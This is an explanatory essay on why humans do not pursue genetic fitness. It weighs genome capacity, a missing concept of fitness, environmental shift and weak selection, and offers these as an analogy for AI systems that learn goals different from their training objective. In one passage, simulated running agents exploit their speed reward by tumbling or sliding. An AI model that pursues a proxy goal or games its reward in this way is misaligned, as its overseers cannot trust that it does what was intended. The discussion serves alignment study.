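# Why humans do not maximise genetic fitness: limited genome capacity or a missing concept?

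## What does it mean to say that humans do not maximise genetic fitness?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Biologists measure its effects using fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes. This process produced human bodies and the drives and abilities that come with human brains. Yet few people organise their lives around passing on their genes. They use contraception, adopt unrelated children, and spend money on art and good food when they could have used it to feed another child.

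The observation comes from evolutionary biology and psychology. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because it looks like a precedent for their own field. Selection favoured genetic fitness for a very long time but produced minds that want other things, so training an AI system towards some outcome may also produce a system that pursues something else. How far the precedent carries over depends on why people lack a fitness goal. Perhaps the human genome was too small to hold the instructions for one. Or perhaps ancestral people could not have had such a goal because they had no concept of genes or fitness, the modern version of which biologists worked out only in the 1960s.

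### Genes, selection coefficients and Hamilton's rule

A gene is a stretch of DNA, passed from parents to offspring, that affects how the body, including the brain, develops or works. Many genes come in several variants. A variant spreads when its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival variants leave of theirs, and the selection coefficient, written *s*, expresses that advantage as a proportion. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives an example with peppered moths. Each moth has 300 offspring, of which 1 per cent survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. In a city black with soot, a variant for dark colouring hides moths from birds and lifts survival to 1.33 per cent, which raises fitness to 4. The selection coefficient is (4 − 3)/3, or about 0.33. If light and dark moths start in equal numbers and always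 have offspring of their own colour, the ratio of dark to light grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in every generation. After seven generations the ratio is (4/3)⁷, about 7.5 to 1, and dark moths make up almost 90 per cent of the population. If *s* were 0.01, they would make up only about 52 per cent after the same seven generations.

Counting offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton put this into mathematical form. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through help to relatives weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor: 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton's rule states that a disposition to help spreads when

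*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number the relative gains. Suppose that a woman forgoes one child of her own and thereby enables her sister to raise three who would otherwise have died. Then *rB* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and genes that dispose people to such help become more common. If the help saves only one of the sister's children, *rB* is 0.5 and those genes dwindle. For a half-sister even three children come to only 0.75.

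Nobody has to do this arithmetic for the rule to hold. A woman who feels affection for the people she grew up with will mostly help her close relatives, even if she has no concept of relatedness.

### Acting as if maximising fitness, and wanting it

The sentence "humans maximise fitness" can mean that selection shaped human drives and abilities, which no one in this dispute denies. It can also mean that people behave as if they were maximising fitness, so that in any environment their actions would be close to what a perfect calculator of inclusive fitness would choose. Or it can mean that people want fitness, in that they represent the spread of their genes as a goal and choose whatever they expect to serve it. A mother who feeds her baby out of love behaves as if she were maximising fitness, but fitness is not her goal. Someone who did want fitness might pursue it badly if they knew little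 about disease or nutrition.

In *The Past Explains the Present*, the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) objected to shifting between these meanings. Many of their colleagues studied behaviour by asking how closely it corresponded to fitness maximisation in present conditions. Robin Dunbar, whom they quote, suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might all express a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Tooby and Cosmides replied that such a correspondence, where it exists, needs explaining. Some mechanism in the organism must produce it, and past selection must have built that mechanism. The mechanism works today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways it depends on. Selection in past environments shaped the genes an organism receives at conception, and it could not respond to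 the future conditions in which that organism would grow up.

Tooby and Cosmides also attributed the error to a confusion between evolution and the mind. Evolution contains feedback, which looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, and some mechanisms in the mind really do pursue goals. People therefore confuse the two levels and conclude that, because evolution favours fitness, organisms must be striving for it. Tooby and Cosmides did not object to "as if" talk as an aid to building models, provided that its users remember it is a metaphor.

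This criticism led to two terms. A fitness maximiser is an agent that represents its own genetic fitness as a goal and chooses whatever it expects to increase that fitness. An adaptation executer acts on evolved drives that used to raise fitness, whether or not they still do. It pursues a proxy, something that was correlated with fitness in the past, as sweetness was with nutrition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, brought the distinction to readers interested in AI, using the taste bud as his example. Humans like sugar and fat because they descend from a long line of people who liked those foods when calories were scarce, ate them and had children. The body today has a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of what they have just eaten, but no record they could consult of what sweetness was good for. Where chocolate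 is cheap, following this drive may make people overweight and leave them with fewer children. Yudkowsky goes too far when he adds that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving, since one cookie would not reduce their number of descendants. But his example is hard to improve on as an account of how a drive can persist after it stops being beneficial.

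### How far people give up fitness for other things

The claim that people are adaptation executers is about their psychology, and Nate Soares tests it in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by asking what they would refuse. Would you let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that served your genes better through mechanical reasoning, if the operation also made you attractive enough to offset any dullness potential mates might notice? If your children could move their minds into silicon and leave their genomes behind, would nearly everything you value about them be gone? Would you agree to die at once so that an entity made of your atoms could spread your genes as much as those atoms allow? A fitness maximiser would readily answer yes to all three. Most people recoil, and Soares asks them to notice that they do so without estimating how many descendants they would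 have. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection should already have found it.

People's answers to strange hypotheticals are weak evidence by themselves. Someone who said they would trade their children's happiness for more copies of their genes would soon lose friends and partners, so a shrewd fitness maximiser would keep quiet. Behaviour is better evidence, and the standard example is sperm donation. A sperm bank lets a man have children whom other people will carry, feed and educate. Few opportunities are better for a fitness maximiser, and he should be willing to pay for this one, but in fact sperm banks pay donors, and few men have even had their sperm tested.

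A commenter on Soares's essay who looked into sperm donation reported that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that clients then pass over a substantial fraction of the men accepted. Donors must also give samples regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which is hard to combine with finding a partner. The commenter still counted the example as evidence against fitness maximising, though less decisive than it first appears, and rough arithmetic supports that verdict. If one applicant in forty is eventually chosen by clients and then fathers twenty children, applying yields half a child on average. Applying takes only a few tests, since the heavier demands begin after acceptance, so a man who wanted to maximise his fitness would at least apply.

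*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, argued that some people do want genetic fitness, under a loose definition that still counts an agent as a maximiser if it does its best by way of proxies. Its author later became unsure what "maximiser" meant and marked the essay as deprecated. A related defence is that people have limited brains and cannot compute every route to more descendants. But a comment on the essay points out that the effort of thinking cannot explain why people neglect sperm banks, an idea that takes only a moment to grasp. That effort may well have mattered among ancestral people, for whom hours spent devising unusual ways to have descendants would seldom have been worthwhile.

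The best candidates for human fitness maximisers came up in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (Cannell and TekhneMakre, 2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a pseudonymous opponent. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, some of them even committing crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted most of these men, along with women who freely decide to have a dozen children and probably Genghis Khan. He rejected Elon Musk, whom Cannell had also proposed, because a rich man trying to spread his genes could make a great many sperm donations. On a strict reading, even the accepted cases are doubtful. A man with a hundred biological children may simply want a hundred children, and Soares's question about minds in silicon would show whether he also wants the copies of his DNA. So there may be a few fitness maximisers, and we need to explain why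 they are so rare.

### Cannell's objection: look at the numbers

Some writers reject this framing and think evolution got what it selected for. Cannell (2023) argues this most forcefully, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. "Alignment" here means agreement between what an optimising process favours and what the minds it produces bring about, and the "sharp left turn" is Soares's forecast that an AI system's abilities could leap ahead while its good conduct failed to keep up. Cannell measures evolution's success by counting copies of genes, and on this measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He doesn't count individuals who fail to reproduce as evidence against his view, since in many species most individuals fail. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals against their own reproduction, there should be ruins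 left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any.

The missing ruins prove little, because only one species is known to have reached the stage at which it could leave any. The head count is a more serious argument. The main reply is that selection within a population raises a gene's relative frequency, and large numbers are at best a by-product. TekhneMakre asks us to imagine a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. That gene spreads to everyone, even if the species then dies out, while a gene with the opposite effects disappears although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that groups and species compete as well, and that humans are not a failure by any sensible measure. TekhneMakre replied that brains evolved almost entirely through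 competition within species, which is the stronger point if the question is what brains were selected for.

The two moved closer together. TekhneMakre stopped calling humans "misaligned with evolution", arguing that evolution has no plans or long-run preferences. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects hard for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Cannell agreed that individual humans do not calculate their inclusive fitness, but called this uninteresting.

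If he is right about the numbers, we still have to explain how creatures that do not aim at fitness came to do so well by it. Cannell's answer is that a brain running on about 20 watts does better with a complicated bundle of proxies than with explicit reasoning about descendants, so a direct fitness goal would have been a bad design.

### Sotala's objection: fitness was never the target

Sotala starts from the mathematics of selection. Suppose a breeder who wants lighter moths has 100 of them, 36 light, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, and lets all of the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate and half of the dark breed. The variant for lightness rises from 60 per cent of the gene pool to 67.5 per cent. Its fitness is 45 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, against 32.5 for the variant for darkness. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures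 measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The equations are the same if hungry birds do the selecting. The favoured trait also changes with circumstances: soot made dark moths fitter in English cities, and cleaner air reversed the advantage. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. For example, bushes that grow trunks can shade out their neighbours until the whole population consists of trees, which put into wood the resources they used to put into fruit.

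In people, this means that selection favoured particular desires, including those for sex, having children and looking after them, as well as others that compete with these. Sotala holds that people have kept those desires, and cites a 2022 survey in which only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. Limiting the number of one's children is also not just a modern behaviour. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births.

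One reader replied that the breeder and the birds differ in a way that does not appear in the equations. A breeder's preference for light moths determines which moths are fit. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, and the favoured colour switches for the same reason. Selection is therefore better described as being about survival and reproduction than about any colour. Sotala answered by separating two arguments that he thought people were confusing. He accepts that a drive can persist after its effect on fitness has changed, but rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour now has nothing to do with what selection favoured. The persistence of parental love supports him on that second point.

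His argument changes the question but does not resolve it. If selection only ever favoured particular traits, we still need to explain why a desire to spread one's genes was never among them. Unlike dark colouring, which loses its value when the air clears, a working desire for fitness would have stayed useful through every change of climate, diet and custom, so its absence is more puzzling.

### Four explanations

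Four explanations are on offer, and each implies a different answer to the question of what would have had to be otherwise.

- According to the capacity explanation, humans lack a fitness goal because the genome could not store or maintain the instructions for one, so a genome with more room for working instructions would have produced people who wanted fitness.
- According to the missing-concept explanation, ancestral brains had no concept of fitness to which a motive could attach, so people would have come to want fitness only if their ancestors had possessed such a concept for long enough for selection to build a motive around it.
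- According to the explanation from environmental shift, human drives tracked fitness well until new surroundings (contraception and the fall in birth rates are the usual evidence) broke the link, so in unchanged surroundings people would still act much as fitness maximisers do, though without wanting fitness.
- According to the explanation from weak selection, a fitness goal would have given its bearers too small an advantage, or for too short a time, to spread, so it would have become common only if wanting fitness had clearly out-reproduced wanting food, sex and status over many generations.

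## Is the genome too small to specify what a person wants?

The capacity explanation starts from the fact that a human genome holds far less information than the wiring of the brain it builds. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), a paper on how young animals manage so much with so little experience. His figures also show how much limited genome capacity can explain.

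### Counting the bits

DNA has four bases, so each base carries at most 2 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. The human genome has about 3 billion bases and can therefore hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which it signals to other neurons, there are 10¹⁴ synapses in all. To record where a synapse leads, the genome would have to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need

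10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own figures give. But he counts conservatively, since many estimates allow a neuron more than 1,000 synapses. With 10¹⁵ synapses the ratio rises to about 6 million.

Small animals do not have this shortage. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would need 302², or about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, roughly 2,000 times as many. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

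The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but that does not rule out a detailed specification of some small part. One per cent of the genome is 6 × 10⁷ bits. At 74 bits per connection, enough to identify the neurons at both ends, that could list about 800,000 connections, more than a hundred times as many as the worm has. No genome could use such a list, because neurons aren't numbered, but the calculation shows that a genome too small to specify the whole brain may still have room to specify a particular circuit. Much of an adult's wiring also comes from experience, so the genome doesn't have to specify it.

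### How short rules make large networks

A genome can hold rules for growing a brain. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is one line long but can wire a grid of any size. Under other rules, growing nerve fibres follow molecules on the surfaces of cells to their destinations. Repeating the same circuit saves more information, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

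Zador adds a different kind of rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays the game as well as possible. This instruction is also very short, but it relies mostly on learning to find the network, and it contains a goal.

Rules for grids and repeated circuits can build the regular layers of a retina, but a repeated circuit has no obvious place for specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to spin a web or a rat's fear of fox odour. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small code could hold such knowledge.

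### A small network that writes a larger one

The experiment uses two artificial neural networks. The larger one does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one stands in for a genome and only produces the larger network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its neurons are connected. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label, which represents the molecular tags on a real neuron. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all of the larger network's weights.

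The researchers start the larger network with random weights and train it briefly on the task. They then train the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights, which it can do only roughly because it is so much smaller. They replace the larger network's weights with this rough copy and repeat the cycle, 500 times for the digits. They want to know how well the larger network performs with the copied weights before any further training.

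| Task | Weights in the larger network | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour images in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour images in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

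Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the genome network's weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so it depended on how the weights were arranged. In the video game BeamRider, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network of 3.3 million weights about 3,500-fold with little loss in its initial score. For HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that must learn to run, their main results come from only 4.9-fold compression.

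The team also tested whether a compressed network would be a good starting point for a new task. A genome network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, which the larger network learned slightly more slowly than from random weights. Results were better with the colour images, where starting from the compressed network cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the uncompressed weights did no better, despite passing on 92 times as many numbers. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features, while transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

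The HalfCheetah result is the most relevant here. Ordinary training rewards forward speed, and the uncompressed agents often achieved it by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, while the compressed agents ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both groups did badly at first, but the compressed agents recovered much faster. If a small genome kept agents from the outcome their training favours, we would expect the compressed agents to cope worse with a change in surroundings, not better. The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated body, mild compression and a handful of runs, and it concerns behaviour rather than goals.

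The experiment shows that a short code can hold much specialised ability. The genome network that reached 94 per cent on digits has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is about 63,000 bits, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the human genome can hold. The compression falls well short of the 620,000-fold that a human brain would need if the genome had to specify all of its wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method suits large brains because the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But a network of that size might perform badly.

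### Does it work without inheriting what parents learned?

The method's designers acknowledge that it departs from biology by writing the trained weights back into the genome network in each cycle, as though children inherited what their parents had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and it is not how natural selection normally works. The team also adjusted both networks by gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which each number should change, whereas evolution relies only on variation and differences in reproduction.

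Evolution-like search can also produce innate ability from a compact code. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed the Lamarckian step. Each of their networks inherits a set of starting weights, learns for a while, and gets a fitness score for how well it then performs. Its offspring inherit the starting weights with random changes, but nothing the parent learned. After 2,000 generations, networks evolved to balance a pole could keep it up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks, but evolution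 had prepared them to learn. On a second task, matching items such as plants and animals to their attributes, 4,000 generations of evolution cut the training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The editors of *eLife*, which published the work as a reviewed preprint, called the evidence incomplete and thought it unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones.

Their experiment had no bottleneck, since the inherited "genome" contained every weight in the network. The same pole-balancing network, evolved without any learning during life, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps. So a genome with ample room can evolve to hold either a finished skill or a readiness to learn, depending on whether selection acts before or after learning. Human reliance on learning therefore may not be a sign of limited genome capacity, because the network came to rely on learning without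 that limit.

Other follow-ups support the original result but don't settle this point. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) also used gradient descent. They trained a small genome network to generate the links between repeated modules in a network that has to remember sequences of binary digits. The number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as the task got harder, while direct training needed more parameters for every added step. With smaller modules, the compressed wiring was also more resistant to random damage. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) gave a language model a wiring pattern inherited from a simulated evolutionary stage, then trained it on 100 million tokens (word fragments), about as much language as a child encounters. In this preliminary work, the model did as well as or better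 than two closely matched models without the inherited wiring.

### The capacity explanation at its strongest

A defender of the capacity explanation can accept all of this. They can grant that a fitness goal might fit into 6 × 10⁹ bits and still argue that bits are scarce enough for every use of them to compete with others, especially as selection must also keep each one intact against mutation. A rule for learning is useful in any habitat, and a liking for sweetness needs few bits because the tongue already has a receptor for sugar. Together they do much of what a fitness goal would do, for far fewer bits. Zador gives this some support. He suggests that the bottleneck favours generic rules, and notes that the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have much the same wiring. On this view, an elaborate goal is the kind of specialised content that a small genome would leave out.

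Yet genomes do contain elaborate and specialised content. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows whose tunnels differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another of these species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. The instructions for a particular style of tunnel must therefore be in the genome, along with those for everything else a mouse does untaught. Human genomes also contain such content. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the recognition of face-like shapes in the womb as an example of innate ability.

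The genome's limited capacity could also count against this explanation. People have separate drives for food, drink, warmth, sex, status and the care of children, and each takes up space in the genome. If space were so scarce, one general goal from which a clever brain could work out the rest might seem to need less of it. A newborn cannot work out that milk serves its fitness, so it would need some drives anyway. But an adult might manage with fewer, so anyone who favours the capacity explanation has to explain why selection kept adding drives instead of encoding the general goal.

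The instruction "Find the behaviour that best spreads your genes" is short in English but probably not in a genome, because it can guide a brain only if the brain already has some idea of what genes are and what helps them to spread. A Go program can improve by playing many games because the rules determine who has won each one. People get no such feedback on how well they spread their genes. Someone who helped a cousin through a hard winter in the Pleistocene never found out how many copies of their genes this added to the population three generations later.

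### What a fitness goal would cost

A line in *Inner Alignment*, an essay that introduces these questions to beginners, calls the objective of maximising inclusive genetic fitness "quite simple". Hamilton's rule does take only three letters and an inequality sign. To see what the objective would cost a genome, it helps to split the price in two:

bits for the goal = bits to point at the concept + bits of the concept that experience does not supply

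Pointing to a concept could take very little information. If a brain held a million concepts in a fixed order, 20 bits would pick out any one of them, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Brains don't keep their concepts in a fixed order, so there is a separate problem of how the genes could find the right one, which more storage would not obviously solve.

Goals differ almost entirely in the size of the second part. For sweetness, the second part is close to nothing, because a signal from the tongue already supplies most of the concept. For fitness in an ancestral human, it was close to the whole concept. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on how trained systems come to have goals of their own, makes this argument in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. Early humans could not infer from anything they saw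 or heard that DNA exists, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To share evolution's objective, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence inclusive fitness. Experience could not have supplied any of that model, so the genome would have had to specify all of it. Proxies can have short descriptions because they refer directly to sensory input.

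A few thousand numbers were enough for the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues to recognise a handwritten 7 because a 7 is a pattern in the pixels they received as input. Sugar can likewise be detected directly by taste. Genes left no comparable pattern in anything an ancestral human could see. The success of the compression experiments is therefore weak evidence about how much genetic information an innate concept of fitness would need.

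It is hard to say how much of the genome an inborn concept of genes would take up. A genetics textbook of 500 pages, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, comes to 12 million bits, or 0.2 per cent of the genome's capacity, so storage alone is evidently not the obstacle. But a textbook is short because its readers already know a language and have years of knowledge about animals, parents and children. An inborn version would have to be a set of rules for growing a circuit that represents genes and connects them to what a person sees and does. It might need far more bits than the textbook, and selection would have had to assemble it from parts that were each useful on their own.

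To make people want genetic fitness, the genome would have to attach a motive to the concept and supply whatever part of the concept they do not learn. A modern biology student learns nearly all of it at school, so her genome would have to supply almost none of it, though it is no larger than her ancestors'. If people had always picked up the idea of genetic fitness as easily as they pick up the idea of a cousin, the genome would have needed only enough bits to attach the motive, and limited capacity would be a poor explanation for its absence. The capacity explanation therefore depends on the missing concept. A fitness goal could have needed too many bits for the ancestral genome only because our ancestors learned almost none of the concept from experience.

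## Would a larger genome have held more working instructions?

A longer genome would have made room for a fitness goal only if selection could have filled the extra length with working instructions and kept mutation from ruining them. Species differ enormously in how much DNA they carry, which suggests that most of it holds no instructions.

### Total DNA and functional DNA

The largest genome yet measured belongs to a small fork fern from New Caledonia. It has about 160 billion bases, some fifty times as many as the human genome. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) quotes an older estimate that lungfish have 60 times as much DNA as people, but more recent sequencing suggests about 30 times as much. Genome size varies a thousandfold among flowering plants. Biologists call this mismatch between genome size and apparent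 complexity the C-value paradox.

The paradox looks much less strange if most DNA does nothing. Half to two-thirds of the human genome consists of inactivated transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves from place to place. Here, a stretch of DNA counts as functional if some change to it would lower the organism's fitness. To find functional DNA, geneticists compare related species and look for sites that have changed less than chance would predict. Such sites are under purifying selection, which removes harmful changes. Using this method, geneticists estimate that 3 to 15 per cent of the human genome is functional.

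Not everyone accepts those figures. In 2012 ENCODE, a large project that mapped biochemical activity along the genome, assigned a function to 80 per cent of it. But a cell can copy a stretch of DNA into RNA without affecting the organism, so activity is poor evidence of function. *The extent of functionality in the human genome* raises a better objection by pointing out that the low estimates depend on treating transposable elements as largely non-functional. The true share may therefore be higher. Still, even if 15 per cent of the human genome is functional, more than 2.5 billion bases are not, so our ancestors were not short of DNA.

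The functional share is also a poor guide to how much information selection has put into a genome. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, first make a naive estimate. The genome takes about 700 megabytes to write down and at least 7 per cent of it is under purifying selection, which gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books. They then explain why this method is unreliable, using a standard model in which a population starts with a random sequence of 5 million bases and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single change would improve it. If each base affects fitness independently, selection changes about three-quarters of the sequence. If every base alters the effects of all the others, evolution stops after about 17 changes. Any further change would then be harmful, so the whole sequence is under purifying selection and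 the naive method gives 10 million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is as random as when it started. Real genes interact less than in that extreme case, but they do interact, so 49 megabytes may be far too high.

### The cost of harmful mutations

Working instructions need upkeep because every child is born with new mutations, some of them harmful. The resulting reduction in a population's average fitness is called its mutation load.

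Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per birth. If they strike at random, a fraction e^(−*U*) of newborns receive none. Now consider the people who carry the fewest harmful mutations in the population. Only e^(−*U*) of their children stay in that group, so the group can keep its size only if its members out-reproduce the average person by a factor of e^*U*. If we set their fitness at 1, then

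mean fitness = e^(−*U*).

The severity of the mutations does not affect the total harm they do to the population. Graur (2017) explains in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* that mildly harmful variants become more common than strongly harmful ones, which cancels out the smaller damage each one does.

*The Case for Junk DNA* gives a range of 70 to 150 new mutations per generation. If a child has 70 and 10 per cent of the genome is functional, about 7 of the mutations fall in functional DNA. Graur estimates that roughly 40 per cent of such mutations are harmful, so the number of new harmful mutations per child, *U*, is 2.8 and mean fitness is e^(−2.8), or 0.06. If fitness is the chance of surviving to reproduce, people would need 16 children each to keep the population steady. With 20 per cent functional, *U* is 5.6, mean fitness is 0.0037 and they would need 270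 each. Doubling the working DNA squares the number of children required, so by this estimate a genome with many more instructions would have been impossible.

Graur used the same reasoning to estimate an upper limit on how much of the genome is functional. He assumed that human populations could have sustained at most two children per person, or four per couple. Even when he allowed for rare mutations, with only 4 per cent of those in functional DNA doing harm, he concluded in the text of his article that at most 15 per cent of the genome can be functional, though the abstract on PubMed gives the figure as 25 per cent. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues add that he counted sites twice, and correcting this would double his limit.

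A calculation that requires 16 children per person for a genome well within the measured range is wrong somewhere. Graur infers that far fewer than 40 per cent of mutations must be harmful. Alternatively, the load model may overestimate how much harmful mutations reduce fitness.

### Why competition softens the limit

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think it does exaggerate, because it compares everybody with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived. Suppose that 5 per cent of the genome is functional and that each harmful variant lowers fitness by half a per cent in someone with one copy. The average person then carries about 320 of them, and the chance of carrying none is around e^(−320), which is effectively zero.

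One proposal is to compare the average person with the fittest one likely to exist. The number of harmful variants per person has a standard deviation of √320, or about 18. In a population of a billion, the person with the fewest will be about five standard deviations below the mean, with some 89 fewer variants than average. If each variant reduces fitness by half a per cent, that person is 1.56 times as fit as the average, whereas the older calculation requires a factor of 4.95. If 10 per cent of the genome is functional, the factor rises only to 1.88. If all of it is functional, the factor is 7.39, or 1.88 if each variant is a tenth as harmful.

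The difference matters because much of natural selection is competition. A mutation may make a man slightly worse at finding food or attracting a mate, but if his rivals have about as many such mutations, somebody still gets the food and the mate, and the population does not shrink. In contrast, a mutation that kills an embryo does so whatever mutations everyone else has.

The softer calculation also has weaknesses. It assumes that harmful effects multiply exactly and that sites vary independently. It also assumes that the average person leaves enough children to replace themselves, so it cannot be used to determine whether a population with twice as many harmful variants would be as healthy. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on how much of the genome is functional, though they consider the evidence for a small share good. They claim that mutation load does not explain why that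 share is small.

### Advantages too small for selection to act on

Chance sets a different limit. Some people leave more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, so the frequency of every variant changes randomly from generation to generation. This genetic drift outweighs selection when the selection coefficient *s* is below about 1/(2*N*ₑ). *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. A common estimate of *N*ₑ for ancestral humans is 10,000, which gives a threshold of 1/20,000, or 0.00005.

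Suppose an inborn circuit raised reproduction by 1 per cent and took 1,000 bases to specify. If the bases contributed equally, each would add 0.00001, a fifth of the threshold, and mutations could degrade the circuit almost as if it had no function. If an error in any base disabled the whole circuit, each base would be worth the full 1 per cent and selection would preserve them all. A larger genome would not change the threshold, which depends on population size.

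The threshold is gradual. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites that all influenced one trait, where selection on each site was too weak to overcome drift. Each site held only about 0.09 bits of information, because selection barely shifted the odds of finding the better variant there. Together the sites held 88 bits, and the trait moved far from where chance would have left it. Selection can therefore use very weak effects when they add up, as they largely do in a trait like height. It is harder to see how selection could build a concept of genes this way if the parts of the circuit for it are useful only in combination.

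### How fast selection adds information

Even if a genome has room, selection needs time to fill it. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a genome by how improbable it would be by chance. A variant that begins as one copy in 1,024 would take over a population by drift alone once in 1,024 tries. If selection makes it take over, selection has added log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of information.

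Later calculations of the speed limit differ by several orders of magnitude. All of them relate information to the differences in reproductive success that selection acts on, which Hledík and colleagues summarise as a single number, the cost of selection. Where a result needs a value for this cost, the table uses 0.03, which they describe as meagre.

| Calculation | Main assumptions | Maximum bits per generation | Effect of a longer genome |
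|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura, 1961 | Selection alone decides the outcome, with no drift | The cost itself: 0.03 | None |
| Worden, 1995 | As for Kimura | About 1 in mammals | None |
| MacKay, 2003 | Parents' genes recombine, and each base adds to fitness independently | About √*G* for *G* bases: 10,000 if *G* is 100 million | Rises with the square root of length |
| Hledík and colleagues, 2022 | Finite population with drift | 2 × *N*ₑ × cost: 600 if *N*ₑ is 10,000 | None |

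The figure for mammals comes from *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, an outline of an argument by Yudkowsky. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he shows how such a limit arises. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which is 3 bits of information. Most mammals have fewer offspring than that.

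MacKay's result is much higher because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Some children get many good variants and others get many bad ones, so a single death can remove many bad variants at once. His assumption that variants have independent effects is generous because, as Peck and Waxman point out, the value of one change in real organisms often depends on others.

Hledík and colleagues don't need that assumption, and the most useful part of their work explains the disagreement. Suppose one individual in a population has a favourable variant and nobody else is allowed to breed. The variant takes over in one generation, but at the greatest possible cost, and selection gains just one bit per unit of cost because most of the cost goes into making the change fast. If selection instead favours the variant very slightly and drift causes the rest of the change, selection can gain up to *N* bits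 per unit of cost, where *N* is the population size. Kimura and Worden left drift out, so their limits apply to the high-cost case.

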